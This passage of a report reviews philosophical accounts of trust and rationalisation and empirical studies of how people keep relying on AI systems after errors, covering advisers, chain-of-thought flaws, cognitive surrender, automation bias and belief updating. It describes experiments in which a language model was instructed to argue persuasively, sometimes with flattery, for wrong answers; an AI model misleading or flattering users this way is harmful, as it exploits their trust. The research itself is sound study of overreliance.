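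Hieronymi doesn't go as far as Hardin, though. She suspects that full trust doesn't rest on probabilities either. But the reasons for full trust have to concern whether the person is trustworthy, so the value of a friendship can't make up for missing reasons.

Victoria McGeer takes nearly the opposite view. She thinks trust is most substantial when the available evidence does not support it, as when parents leave a teenager in charge of the house even though the teenager has let them down before. According to the encyclopedia, she thinks such trust can be rational because the parents' hope can encourage the teenager to live up to it. If the teenager is likely to respond, the parents have grounds to expect good behaviour after all.

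Annette Baier warns that trust is a "fragile plant" that may not survive having its roots inspected, even if they were healthy. So a friendship that breaks down under questioning wasn't necessarily flawed. She tests trust by asking what the trusted person is counting on to keep it going, and whether the other person's learning this would destabilise it. Trust that someone keeps through threats, or by hiding his own untrustworthiness, probably fails this test. Like Schwitzgebel and Ellis, Baier looks behind the stated reasons to what actually sustains the attitude, but she looks for it in the person who is trusted rather than the person who trusts.

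### Whether any of this applies to an AI system

Many of these philosophers would say that people can rely on an AI system but not trust it. People rely on alarm clocks, and a clock that fails to ring disappoints its owner but doesn't betray him. Baier and Hieronymi both treat openness to betrayal as a mark of trust. Hieronymi adds, following Richard Holton, that feelings such as betrayal and resentment are part of how we regard responsible people, not objects. Baier's theory also requires the trusted party to act out of goodwill, while other theories require it to treat someone's counting on it as a reason to act. If an assistant has no goodwill and recognises no such reason, it can't be trusted in any of these senses, however accurate it is.

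On what Jones calls risk-assessment views, trusting someone simply means relying on them because the risk seems low, so people could easily trust an AI research assistant in this sense. Critics object that these views don't distinguish trust from reliance. Katherine Hawley holds that trusting someone means believing that they have a commitment and will act on it. A company can commit itself to accurate citations, but it is much less clear that its software can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that most philosophers would accept trust in robots as coherent only if it shares important features with trust between people.

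For a tool that looks up cases, the reliance view seems right. The researcher may feel let down, even betrayed, by an invented case, but it would be odd to say that the assistant had wronged her. She could more reasonably say that of the company that sold it. People may come to regard more companionable systems as they regard friends, but that wouldn't settle whether the attitude was appropriate.

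Some of the arguments about friends carry over to AI systems better than others:

- **Baker's argument** loses most of its force. If there is something special about believing a friend, it comes from the friendship and from what friends owe each other. The researcher doesn't owe her assistant the benefit of the doubt.
- **Jones's comparison with emotion** could still describe how people behave. A user who has grown fond of a chatbot might well overlook its failures. But this would explain her resistance without justifying it.
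- **Keren's reason against precautions** has no obvious counterpart. It makes sense between people because checking up on someone who has asked us to take her word means not taking it. Looking up a citation is no such slight.
- **Hieronymi's argument** survives, at least the part about reasons. The firm has paid for the assistant, it is available at 2 AM, and using it spares the researcher some embarrassment. These may be good reasons to use it, but they have no bearing on whether its next citation is real.
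- **McGeer's argument** mostly fails. Silently hoping that the assistant will do better can't affect whether the case it cites exists. Typing some encouragement into the prompt might improve the answer, but she could find out by trying it, and the results would be ordinary evidence.

Hardin's account of updating trust suits an assistant better than a friend. Trust is always partial on his account, which is hardly a problem here because nobody needs to trust a citation tool completely. He also argues that people are trustworthy because they want the relationship to continue and so take the other person's interests into account. This describes the company behind an assistant better than the software. The encyclopedia's objection is that an employer who wants to keep his staff can still neglect any interest of theirs that they don't know he is neglecting. Similarly, a company that wants to keep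 its customers has less incentive to fix errors they never notice.

Baier's warning doesn't apply to the assistant, because an inspection won't change its accuracy. Customers' trust in the company fails her test if the company keeps them partly because they rarely check the answers, and they would leave if they knew how much it depended on that.

Genuine trust therefore complicates matters less for AI systems than for friends. Someone who stands by a friend against the evidence can appeal to loyalty, though philosophers disagree about how far that excuses her. A user can't appeal to loyalty to justify standing by an assistant, so if she resists evidence more than its record warrants, she has made a mistake, though not necessarily by rationalising. The question of whether her attitude counts as trust can stay open, because Schwitzgebel and Ellis apply their account to beliefs. She can rationalise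 the belief that the assistant is rarely wrong even if it is something she can only rely on, like a clock, and not trust.

### Whether rationalisation can be useful

Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, argues that rationalisation does not deserve its bad reputation. He uses the word in a slightly different sense, in which people rationalise when they act and then make up the beliefs and desires that would have made the action sensible. They often go on to adopt these beliefs and desires as their own.

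Cushman points out that rationalisation can still be useful, because people also act from instinct, habit and social norms, all of which can contain useful information. An infant pulls back from a high edge by instinct, without any belief about heights. If the infant then concludes that heights are dangerous, that belief is true, even though it wasn't the reason the infant pulled back. Habits can work the same way. People often remember that they liked a restaurant after forgetting everything they ate there. By asking what would make sense of a habit, they can recover some of what they once learned and use it in new situations where the habit gives no guidance.

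A user who rationalises her trust in an AI system may still have good grounds for it. A researcher might open her AI assistant every morning out of habit. When it invents a case, she asks herself why she uses it so much and concludes that it must be reliable. She made up that belief after the fact to explain her habit, but if hundreds of good answers formed the habit, the belief may be a fair summary of a record she can no longer recall.

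In commentary published with the article, Kyle Stanford, Ashley Thomas and Barbara Sarnecka raised a problem of double counting. The habit persists after someone infers a belief from it, so it can prompt the same inference again. Suppose the researcher's habit is equivalent to nine successes and one failure, which supports a belief of 0.9. If she counts her continued use as another success each week, her belief will rise to 0.95 after ten weeks, even though she has checked no new answers.

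They also cited experiments in which rationalising made beliefs less accurate. People judged that a child left alone was in more danger if the parent had gone to meet a lover than if the parent had gone to work, though the circumstances were otherwise the same. Jake Quilty-Dunn described a study in which people who had just eaten beef jerky were less inclined to think that cows have emotions than people who had eaten cashews, though neither snack gave them any evidence about cows. Quilty-Dunn's explanation is that people adjust their beliefs to protect their self-image as good and competent, which is close to what the proud researcher does.

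Ellis and Schwitzgebel objected that Cushman had left out the most typical kind of rationalisation. Dana talks herself into keeping the money before she walks off with it, so she reasons to give herself permission rather than to learn from what she did. They also stressed the harm to other people, who can't reach her real reasons by arguing with her. The philosopher Jason D'Cruz thought the rationaliser herself was at risk, because someone who plans with false beliefs tends to defeat her own aims. He imagined a scientist who tells herself that her critics can't grasp her original ideas, and who may stick to a failing project even when it threatens her career.

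Other critics doubted that rationalisation is as common or as powerful as Cushman assumed. One of his main examples was an experiment that tricked people into thinking they had chosen one holiday destination over another, such as Greece over Thailand. They then rated the "chosen" place more highly. Tom Stafford and, separately, Audun Dahl and Talia Waltzer pointed out that the change was less than a tenth of a point on a six-point scale. Stafford found larger effects in older studies, but even the best known of them, from 1959, moved ratings by only about 13% of the scale. If merely choosing something shifts people's opinions of it this little, having picked an AI assistant may not be enough to keep someone loyal to it through a run of bad answers.

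Cushman accepted that the standard laboratory methods usually produce small effects, but argued that this was to be expected because the experimenters had assigned the "choices" at random. A sensible participant would therefore have learned little by looking inward for a reason. On the more basic objection, he conceded that he had used one name for two things. Self-serving rationalisation makes people look good to themselves or others and generally worsens their reasoning, while self-benefitting rationalisation draws information from habits, instincts and norms and should generally improve it. He left open whether the same mental process produces both.

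In this report, rationalised trust means self-serving trust. The researcher who infers reliability from her own habit of using the system may be doing something better, depending on how the habit formed. If she looked up the citations and kept coming back because they were real, her habit is evidence of accuracy. If she came back because the answers were quick and well written, her habit mostly reflects speed and style, and an invented case that nobody caught would have strengthened it as much as a real one.

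## Do people who keep relying on an AI system know that it was wrong?

People can excuse an error only if they at least suspect that there was one. If participants in a study keep relying on an AI system after it has given wrong answers, researchers therefore have to establish that the participants noticed the errors before asking whether they rationalised them.

A person can suspect that the system was wrong without knowing it. If a case name in her memo looks odd, the legal researcher can decide that it only looks odd because the case is old, and never search for it.

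### Learning that an adviser is wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which the researchers controlled how accurate the advisers were. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated how sure they were of each answer. One question asked whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball. Participants then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor", for up to five minutes each, and answered again.

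The adviser was usually a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer, right or wrong. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers measured how often participants switched to its answer.

In the first experiment, 123 students learned the right answer after every conversation. In the second, 128 students got no feedback. In both, the fifth question was one the participant had been very unsure about. In the third, 420 students were randomly assigned to get feedback or no feedback. This experiment used the question each student had most confidently got right, so anyone who switched was giving up a correct answer. The participants in the fourth were adults recruited online. They all got feedback, and for some of them, other participants played the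 adviser.

These are the shares who switched to the AI adviser's answer in the fifth conversation:

| Experiment | Feedback | Participant's view of the fifth question | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Unsure | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | Unsure | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | Sure, and right | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 | No | Sure, and right | 38% | not tested | 48% |
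| 4 | Yes | Sure, right or wrong | 90% | 55% | not tested |

People who got feedback relied much more on an adviser with a good record. Without feedback, whether the adviser had been right or wrong four times in a row made no detectable difference (the gap between 38% and 48% is small enough to be chance). Continued reliance without feedback is therefore very weak evidence of how people respond to errors they know about.

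The 67% who switched in the third experiment ended up with a wrong answer, but switching was reasonable. Feedback had shown them that the adviser had been right all four times and that two of their own four confident answers were wrong.

Reliance on the AI adviser was also high from the start. In the first conversation of the fourth experiment, before participants had any track record to judge by, the model persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it, while human advisers persuaded 50%. Jones and colleagues conclude that people start out trusting language models and lose that trust when they learn of errors. People who never learn of the errors therefore have no reason to stop trusting the model.

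The experiments were short, and the stakes were low. Participants had five conversations in one sitting and earned no money for right answers. The feedback was also unusually good, because it was immediate and came from a source nobody had reason to doubt. Hall, by contrast, heard about his missing cases from opposing counsel, who stood to benefit if he was wrong.

### Following an adviser after four known errors

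The 61% in the first experiment is separate from the 21% in the third, and more puzzling. These participants had just learned four times in a row that the adviser was wrong, yet most of them still took its answer when it disagreed with them on a question they were unsure about. The researchers calculated that guessing would have produced about 40% switching, so the adviser still had influence. The group had only 37 people.

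Feedback rules out the first of the five explanations of continued reliance, that people had not noticed the earlier errors. The second, a high opinion based on a longer record, is harder to rule out. Suppose a participant initially believed that AI advisers were right 90% of the time, with a prior strength of 10. Four errors would lower that estimate to 9/14, or 64%. The average participant was 21% sure of the answer in question, on a scale where 0 is a coin toss and 100 is certainty, which amounts to a 60% chance of being right. If the participant's and adviser's mistakes are independent, the adviser's answer is still slightly more likely to be right when the two disagree, at 54%. With a prior strength below about eight, the participant should have kept their own answer.

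But participants' ratings don't fit this explanation well. When asked how likely they would be to follow the adviser's advice in a real situation, they gave the always-wrong adviser an average of 2.5 out of 7, against 4.1 for the always-right one. They also said the always-wrong adviser had often been wrong. These ratings came after the fifth conversation, so they may not match what people thought when they switched, but they suggest that most people's opinion of it had fallen a lot.

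The third explanation was that a user expects mistakes and checks each answer. Participants could not look anything up, but they could judge the adviser's argument on its merits and follow it without trusting the adviser. In the third experiment, conversations changed more answers than a one-line message naming an answer did (42% against 17%), so the arguments mattered. But judging the argument did not work as a check. In the fifth conversations of the first experiment, the adviser persuaded participants 82% of the time when it argued for a false answer and 76% of the time when it argued for a true one.

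The fourth explanation, that people rely on a system without having a good opinion of it, fits the ratings best. Participants didn't know the answer, had nobody else to ask and lost nothing by being wrong.

Participants may also have rationalised their trust, for example by deciding that the first four questions were unusually tricky. This seems less likely here than at the law firm, because nobody had chosen the adviser or had to defend it. Other factors, such as flattery, could also have distorted their judgement. When the AI adviser flattered a participant in its first message, the participant was more likely to end up agreeing with it, although flattery is not evidence that its answers about billiard balls were right. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the agreement.

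People who knew that an adviser was wrong also didn't necessarily know why. Participants whose adviser was always wrong thought honest errors and instructions to mislead them were about equally likely explanations (5.7 and 5.9 out of 7), although the adviser had in fact been instructed to mislead them. Someone who concludes that the errors were honest has accepted a kind of excuse, which was false in this case, but may have had no motive for accepting it.

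### Doubting an answer without doubting the adviser

People who get no feedback can still notice that something is wrong. In the first conversation of the second experiment, among participants who were confident of their answers and disagreed with the adviser, it persuaded 88% when it argued for the truth and 54% when it argued for a falsehood. The gap was similar in the early conversations of the third experiment (81% against 48%). Yet people who had resisted the always-wrong adviser early were no less likely than others to follow it at the end.

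Jones and colleagues suggest that participants were sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. Some arithmetic supports this. Suppose someone thinks the adviser is right 90% of the time and that she herself is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree on a two-option question, exactly one of them is right, and the chance that it is the adviser is

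(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.79.

A participant who disagrees with the adviser should think that her own answer is probably wrong, unless she is more than 90% sure of it. Participants had little justification for being that sure, since 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were incorrect.

This can only be part of the explanation, because many participants did stick to their own answers, and someone who does that should think at least a little less of the adviser. Their ratings suggest that they did. In the second experiment, participants said that the always-wrong adviser had been wrong more often than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 out of 7). Their reliance had not changed, despite this slight shift in opinion.

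So people can suspect an error without changing how they use the system. The researcher might doubt a citation, leave it out of the memo, and go on using the assistant as before. She may never have decided that the citation was wrong, so she has not necessarily excused an error.

### Flaws that readers miss

An AI system's explanation can also contain evidence of its mistake. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, studied this with step-by-step explanations (chains of thought). Each of 800 participants saw one picture with a short scenario, an AI system's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and its reasoning. Some explanations were sound. In others, the researchers had removed an important step, added a contradiction, or inserted a made-up detail. Participants then said whether the reasoning contained an error, how far they agreed with the verdict,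 and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

They flagged 69% of the contradictions and 66% of the made-up details, but only 39% of the missing steps. They also flagged 15.5% of the sound explanations, so some of the correct flags were probably lucky.

Trust depended heavily on whether people had flagged the flaw:

| What participants saw | Average trust (1–7) | Average agreement (1–7) |
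|---|---|---|
| Flawed reasoning, flaw flagged | 1.99 | 3.30 |
| Flawed reasoning, flaw missed | 3.12 | 4.08 |
| Sound reasoning | 3.23 | 4.21 |

People who noticed the flaw in an explanation trusted the system much less, while those who missed it trusted the system about as much as people whose explanations had no flaw. Averaged across both groups, trust fell only a little, so someone who looked only at the average might wrongly conclude that people forgive errors easily.

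Someone who flagged a flaw and still trusted the system would be a better candidate for rationalisation. There can't have been many such people, because those who flagged a flaw gave an average trust rating of 1.99 on a scale that starts at 1. With that average, at most a quarter of them can have rated their trust at 5 or above. Some of those may have had a good reason, such as thinking that the verdict was right even though an argument for it was bad.

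The researchers did not control who noticed the flaw, so something other than noticing it may explain the lower trust. Participants who already disliked AI, or who disagreed with the verdict, may have read the reasoning more suspiciously and been quicker to call it wrong. The researchers also asked everyone directly whether there was an error, which an ordinary chatbot doesn't do. Each participant saw only one explanation, so they had no record of the AI's earlier answers to weigh against the flaw.

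Participants flagged errors 50% of the time when the explanation was hedged and 41% of the time when it was worded confidently, but their average trust hardly changed. A confidently worded system can therefore keep some of its users' trust because they miss its errors, without their having to excuse them.

### Answers adopted with little scrutiny

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish this from using a tool, such as a calculator, to help with one's own reasoning. In three experiments, people tried to solve seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer, and most could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short rationale for each.

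In the first experiment, with 359 people, those who had the chatbot opened it for just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its correct answers 93% of the time and its wrong answers 80% of the time. People working alone got 46% of the puzzles right. Those with the chatbot got 71% right when it was accurate and 32% when it was not.

Most of them don't seem to have noticed the wrong answers. People with the chatbot were more confident in their results than people without it (77% against 65%), and their confidence did not fall significantly as they received more wrong answers. Shaw told the news site PsyPost that he believes users often surrender without realising it (Dolan, 2026, *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*).

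The 80% may overstate how much people surrendered. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to give to these puzzles anyway, and people working alone were wrong more than half the time. Some participants presumably thought of the wrong answer first and then saw the chatbot give the same one. The drop in accuracy from 46% to 32% is better evidence that the chatbot misled people.

In the third experiment, some participants got 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had got it right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% among people who got neither money nor feedback. Because the same participants got both, either could have caused the difference. Feedback helps people find out that the chatbot makes mistakes, and money gives them a reason to check its next answer.

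Even so, they accepted 58% of the wrong answers. The chatbot was right about half the time, while people with the same rewards and feedback got 64% right on a puzzle they had to solve alone. Relying on the chatbot without checking was therefore a poor policy on average, although people may have opened it mainly for the puzzles they found hardest. Shaw and Nave stress that surrender is not inherently irrational, since the system may be better than the person. Surrender isn't rationalisation either if the user doesn't notice any error.

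### Evidence ignored and evidence overridden

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated advice when other available information contradicts it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) calls the bias weak if the user never consults that information, and strong if the user has looked at it and still follows the system.

It can be hard to tell from the outcome whether people missed the evidence of an error or saw it and trusted the system anyway. The paper cites a 1992 flight simulator study in which an automated checklist told pilots to shut down the wrong engine. Three-quarters of them did, compared with a quarter of those who had a traditional checklist. The cockpit instruments contradicted the advice, but the percentages don't show whether the pilots failed to read them or read them and still believed the checklist.

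An experiment by Rosbach and colleagues comes closer to isolating strong automation bias. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, with and without AI assistance. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, they replaced their own assessment with the AI's. This made the estimate better 29 times and worse 38 times. Jovchevski and colleagues count the 38 worse estimates as strong automation bias.

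They consider the objection that this might be rational deference, meaning that the user treats another's judgement as more credible than their own because of whose judgement it is. An expert who is unsure of her estimate and has seen the system do well may be right to defer to it. They reply that trust is excessive when it goes beyond what the system can do, however confident the user feels. In their example, a loan officer thinks an applicant with an irregular income is probably creditworthy, but isn't sure. He knows the AI scoring system learned from data with too few such applicants. He follows its high-risk label anyway, citing his good experience with it in general.

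The example works because the officer knows why the system's general record doesn't cover this case. The pathologists' case is less clear. If an expert follows the same policy in all 67 cases, she can't be biased only in the 38 that turned out badly. The policy looks poor, since it did harm more often than good, but whether she could have known that depends on what she had seen of the system's record.

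Strong automation bias can therefore be deference, rationalisation or both, because the term describes how someone treated contrary evidence, not why. Suppose the legal researcher searches a database for a case her assistant cited, finds nothing, and keeps the citation. She might know that the database is missing many old cases and that the assistant has usually been right when the two disagreed. Then she is deferring for a good reason, and it would be harsh to call it bias. She might instead assume that computers don't invent things, which is a mistake but not necessarily a motivated one. Or, because she bought the assistant, she might say that the database must be incomplete, though she would have treated the same blank result as conclusive against a rival product. Then she is both deferring to the assistant and rationalising her deference.

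People can also get an excuse for a system's errors from someone else. Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people trusted an automated aid more after hearing why it might make errors, even though they knew it had made twice as many errors as they had. The participants may have given the explanation too much weight, but accepting an explanation they were given isn't enough to show that they did so because they wanted to keep trusting the aid.

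The paper accepts that a single mistake need not much lower people's trust in a system they expect to make some, but argues that if they repeatedly give up correct judgements for the system's wrong ones, their deference becomes hard to justify unless their trust falls. Even repeated deference without a fall in trust can't identify rationalisation, because someone who is merely slow to learn would do the same.

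### Preferring not to know

A harder case lies between not noticing an error and excusing it. The researcher suspects that one of the citations in her memo is wrong. She could check it in a few minutes, but she persuaded the firm to buy the assistant and would rather not find out, so she files the memo. Jovchevski and colleagues would call this weak automation bias, because she never consulted the contrary evidence, and they regard weak bias as a kind of negligence. Unlike a negligent user, though, the researcher thought of checking and decided not to.

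The checking rule shows what has gone wrong. With the earlier figures, a check takes 15 minutes and skipping it has an expected loss of 18.2, so she should check. Now suppose she would give up 30 minutes to avoid the embarrassment of finding an error. There is an 18.2% chance that she will find one, which adds about 5.5 minutes to the expected cost of checking. At 20.5 minutes, checking no longer seems worthwhile. (She has left out the embarrassment of having a judge find the error later, which would probably be worse.)

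In this example, the evidence she has supports her belief. Her pride has affected what evidence she collects, but not how she weighs it. This is motivated reasoning in the broad sense, but it isn't yet rationalisation, because she hasn't produced a justification. She starts to rationalise if she tells herself that the assistant is always fine on this kind of question, and believes it because it gives her an excuse not to check. Her trust also becomes unjustified if she later counts the memo as another success because nobody complained.

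Most people who don't check are probably saving effort rather than avoiding bad news. Psychologists have long used this tendency to explain automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues cite work by Skitka and colleagues in which people made fewer such errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or accuracy, which suggests that some of them could have checked all along but hadn't bothered. The improvement in Shaw and Nave's third experiment could have the same explanation, and neither result requires us to suppose that people were afraid of what they would find.

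Others follow a system they doubt in order to protect themselves. In a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers that the same paper cites, many did not think tools for predicting reoffending were particularly reliable, but preferred to use them because doing so reduced their own professional risk. Since they did not think highly of the tools to begin with, they had no need to avoid learning about errors.

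The researcher who would rather not know would hope that a colleague who happened to look up the case kept the result to himself, whereas someone who skipped the check to save 15 minutes would be glad to hear it. The experiments on advisers, explanations and puzzles gave participants little reason to avoid finding out, because they had not chosen the system and nobody would blame them for its mistakes.

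## How much do people's beliefs change when they see an AI system fail?

People who learn that an AI system was wrong can lower their opinion of it too much or too little. In a 2015 paper, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey described what they called algorithm aversion. As Anthis and colleagues summarise it, people stop using fairly simple algorithmic tools after seeing even minor mistakes, and penalise a tool more harshly than they would a human adviser. Biswas and colleagues add that trust can drop further than Bayesian updating would suggest, so people reject even algorithms that are better than the alternative.

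A sharp drop in belief can be justified, but giving up a tool that is still the best one available is a mistake. The legal researcher would make this mistake if she cancelled her subscription over one invented case. Other researchers have found people favouring algorithms over human judgement, so we can't assume that users will trust AI too little or too much.

### Ten rounds of feedback

Biswas and colleagues took the most detailed measurements, using their scripted assistant, which was right 30%, 60% or 90% of the time depending on the task. Each of 240 American adults did ten rounds of every task, for a total of 7,200 rounds. In each round, participants either answered the question themselves or let the AI answer for them, and good performance earned a bonus. They then saw the AI's answer next to the correct one, so unlike most users, they learned of every error. Finally, they moved a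 slider between 0 and 100 to show how likely they thought the AI was to be right next time.

Before each task, participants also predicted how one right or one wrong answer would change their opinion of the AI. The researchers could use these predictions, which reflected how firmly each participant held their initial opinion, to work out how far that opinion should move by the participant's own standard.

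On average, people changed their beliefs about half as much as the updating formula prescribes. The researchers measured this as the slope of reported changes against prescribed changes, where 1 would mean that people moved exactly as far as they should and 0 that feedback made no difference. The slope was 0.52 when the researchers used only the most coherent forecasts, and between 0.47 and 0.49 when they also included less coherent ones.

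Psychologists call this conservatism, and had found it in other settings decades before anyone studied chatbots. That is one reason not to read it as loyalty to AI. Another is that the slope covers successes as well as failures. Someone protecting an assistant's reputation would be slow to react when it failed but quick to give it credit, whereas these participants were slow in general. When Biswas and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found a slight tendency in the opposite direction: for results that were equally surprising, people were a little less likely to change their report after a correct answer than after a wrong one. (Someone who already rates the AI near 100 has little room to go up, which may explain part of this.)

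People's beliefs about the AI were also only loosely tied to whether they let it answer. If a participant's belief in the AI was ten points lower, the odds that they would let it answer were about 17% lower, which would reduce a 50% chance to about 45%. People who felt more confident in their own ability also let the AI answer less often, even when they thought equally well of it. So a researcher could think noticeably less of her AI assistant after it invented a case and still give it nearly as many questions as before.

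Participants' experience on one task slightly influenced their expectations for the next. The researchers estimate that participants who had just finished the task on which the AI was 90% accurate started the next one about five points more optimistic than those who had just finished the task on which it was 30% accurate. Biswas and colleagues consider any such carry-over irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That seems too strict, since participants used the same assistant throughout, and five points is a cautious response to a 60-point difference in accuracy.

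They also report that a belief ten points higher at the end of one task was associated with a starting belief three to four points higher on the next. Much of this association may arise because some people are more optimistic about AI throughout. It almost disappeared when the researchers compared each participant only with themselves.

### Forecasting one's own reaction

A researcher might forecast that one invented case would lower her confidence in the system from 90 to 80. If she still says 90 after it happens, she has departed from her own standard as well as a statistician's. She may have a good reason, such as learning that her question was very ambiguous, but it has to be something she didn't know when she made the forecast.

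Many people find such questions hard to answer coherently. Biswas and colleagues could use between 343 and 567 of the 720 pairs of forecasts, depending on how strictly they checked them. Some participants' replies implied that a failure would raise their opinion of the AI. Identical replies to both questions are also unusable, because the formula then implies an infinitely strong prior.

Even sensible-looking replies can conflict with the formula. Someone who starts at 90 might say that a correct answer would take them to 95 and a wrong one to 85. The ten-point gap implies a prior strength of 9, but with that strength the formula gives 91 and 81, because a failure lowers an already high belief much more than a success raises it. This person has a view about how quickly they would learn, but no prior strength reproduces both of their answers.

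The forecasts are also hypothetical, and people may be poor at predicting how they will react to a failure. A participant whose beliefs changed less than they forecast may have resisted the evidence, or may have made a bad forecast and then reacted reasonably. Asking for a forecast could also change the reaction, if people try to stay consistent with what they said.

### Reports that did not move

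An average slope of one half could mean that everyone changes their belief half as much as they should, or that some people adjust fully and others not at all. In the reanalysis to distinguish these possibilities, the reported belief did not change at all in 67.3% of the 7,200 rounds, and it changed by less than five points in 76.4%. Biswas and colleagues then recalculated the slope, leaving out more and more of the unchanged reports.

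| Reports included | Slope | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All reports that they could compare with the formula | 0.494 | 0.405 to 0.586 |
| Without the tasks that a model of no change fitted best | 0.682 | 0.590 to 0.792 |
| Only tasks with at least two changes | 0.719 | 0.617 to 0.835 |
| Only the reports that changed | 0.949 | 0.831 to 1.081 |

The slider records only the beliefs people report, which may differ from the beliefs they hold, so it doesn't establish that people ignore most feedback or that they learn almost perfectly from the rest.

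Suppose a participant starts at 90 with a prior strength of 10, and the AI then fails twice. After each failure, her actual belief moves half as far as the formula prescribes, and she reports it rounded to the nearest ten.

| | Formula | Her real belief | Her report |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90.0 | 90.0 | 90 |
| After one failure | 81.8 | 85.9 | 90 |
| After two failures | 75.0 | 82.5 | 80 |

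Her first report doesn't change, though her belief has dropped by four points. Her second report drops by ten points, when the formula gives a drop of about seven. Looking only at reports that changed would leave out the rounds that show her slowness, so she would seem to overreact even though she is learning at half the proper speed. The slope of 0.949 could come from people like her, or from a minority who learn well among a majority who pay no attention. Biswas and colleagues therefore treat the slope as a description of the reports, not as evidence of near-Bayesian learning.

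People may also leave a slider alone because they are tired, or because nothing rewards them for recording a small change. The evidence often justifies only a small change. After a correct answer, a participant at 90 with a prior strength of 10 should go up by less than one point, so not moving the slider would be nearly correct. Bigger surprises made people more likely to move it.

This can't explain every flat report, though. Some participants never moved the slider in their 30 rounds, even though the results should have surprised them about as much as anyone else. The average gap between belief and outcome was 44 points for them and 45 for other participants. Both groups' reports also started roughly 30 points from the AI's actual accuracy. By the end of a task, the other participants had narrowed that distance to 21 points, while theirs was still 30. They therefore had plenty to learn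 from the results, but either did not learn it or did not report it.

Biswas and colleagues fitted simple models of learning to 656 sets of ten reports, and a model in which beliefs never change fitted best in 233 of them. It fitted best on all three tasks for 42 of the 240 participants and on none for 125, which suggests that some people are more prone to flat reports than others. Knowledge of AI, enjoyment of hard thinking and general trust in automation did not predict which people these were. These classifications are uncertain because each relies on only ten reports. When the researchers simulated people whose beliefs never changed, the procedure identified them correctly only 60% of the time.

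### More errors and easier errors

Anthis and colleagues measured reliance by how much people would pay to use an AI tool, instead of asking them what they believed. The 577 participants first watched the tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them. They then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, with a prize of $0.50 if it succeeded. The computer drew a random price, and participants paid that price if they had bid at least that much, so it made sense to bid exactly what the chance was worth to them.

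Average bids fell from $0.27 after one failure to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. A bid of $0.27 for a $0.50 prize suggests a belief that the tool had about a 54% chance of success, and a bid of $0.21 suggests 42%. The tool had succeeded 90% of the time for the group that saw one failure and 50% of the time for the group that saw five, so a 40-point difference in success rate corresponded to a difference of about 12 points in belief. Under the updating formula, this fits a prior strength of about 23.

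That much stubbornness is reasonable for people who may have used similar tools before. But the calculation is rough. Participants had to write the prompts themselves when they used the tool, so a low bid could reflect doubts about their own skill. Cautious people also bid less than a gamble is worth on average. For the same reasons, the low bids from people who had seen the tool succeed nine times out of ten don't prove algorithm aversion.

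The system failed on the simplest diagrams for half of the participants and on the most complex for the other half. The researchers expected failures on simple diagrams to do more damage, because earlier studies had found that people think a system is less accurate when it fails at something easy. Average bids were $0.23 after easy failures and $0.25 after hard ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Questionnaire ratings of how useful AI is fell slightly more after easy failures, so easy failures may have affected people's opinions without much affecting their bids.

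Even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret. The tool failed on only one kind of diagram, so the best response was to bid less for that kind and keep bidding for the other. An average over all bids doesn't show whether people did this.

### When the error happens

Under the updating formula, one mistake in 14 answers has the same effect whether it comes first or last. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) found that people's trust ratings can depend on when the mistake occurs. Each of the 364 participants played either a military operator looking for security risks or a moderator protecting children on social media, and watched an AI system classify 14 pictures. The system made at most one mistake, which was a serious or minor false alarm. Participants could see the picture and judge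 the mistake for themselves. They rated their trust once, after the last picture.

Trust was lowest, at 2.72 out of 5, when a serious mistake came at the end, compared with 3.35 after a minor mistake at the end. Military operators who finished on a serious mistake rated their trust more than 0.8 points lower than those who saw no mistakes, while those who finished on a minor mistake trusted the system about as much as those who saw none. Among the social media moderators, no such difference was statistically significant.

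A severe error can reduce trust without changing anyone's estimate of the system's accuracy. An operator may still think the system is right 93% of the time but be less willing to depend on it after seeing how bad the other 7% can be. As with the checking rule, higher stakes call for more caution even when the estimated accuracy is the same.

The effect of timing is harder to justify, unless participants thought that the system was getting worse. Freel and colleagues attribute it to recency bias, the tendency to give recent events too much weight. But people who saw the mistake first then saw 13 correct answers before anyone asked for their opinion, so their trust might have fallen just as far and then recovered.

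To tell these apart, researchers have to measure trust straight after the error. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) did this in a driving simulator in *How Can I Trust You?*. Forty people could watch YouTube on a tablet while an automated system drove, but they remained responsible for safety. In the last of three drives, the car twice swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds, early in the drive for half of the drivers and late for the others. Drivers rated their current trust in the system aloud eight times during the drive, on a scale from 1 to 7.

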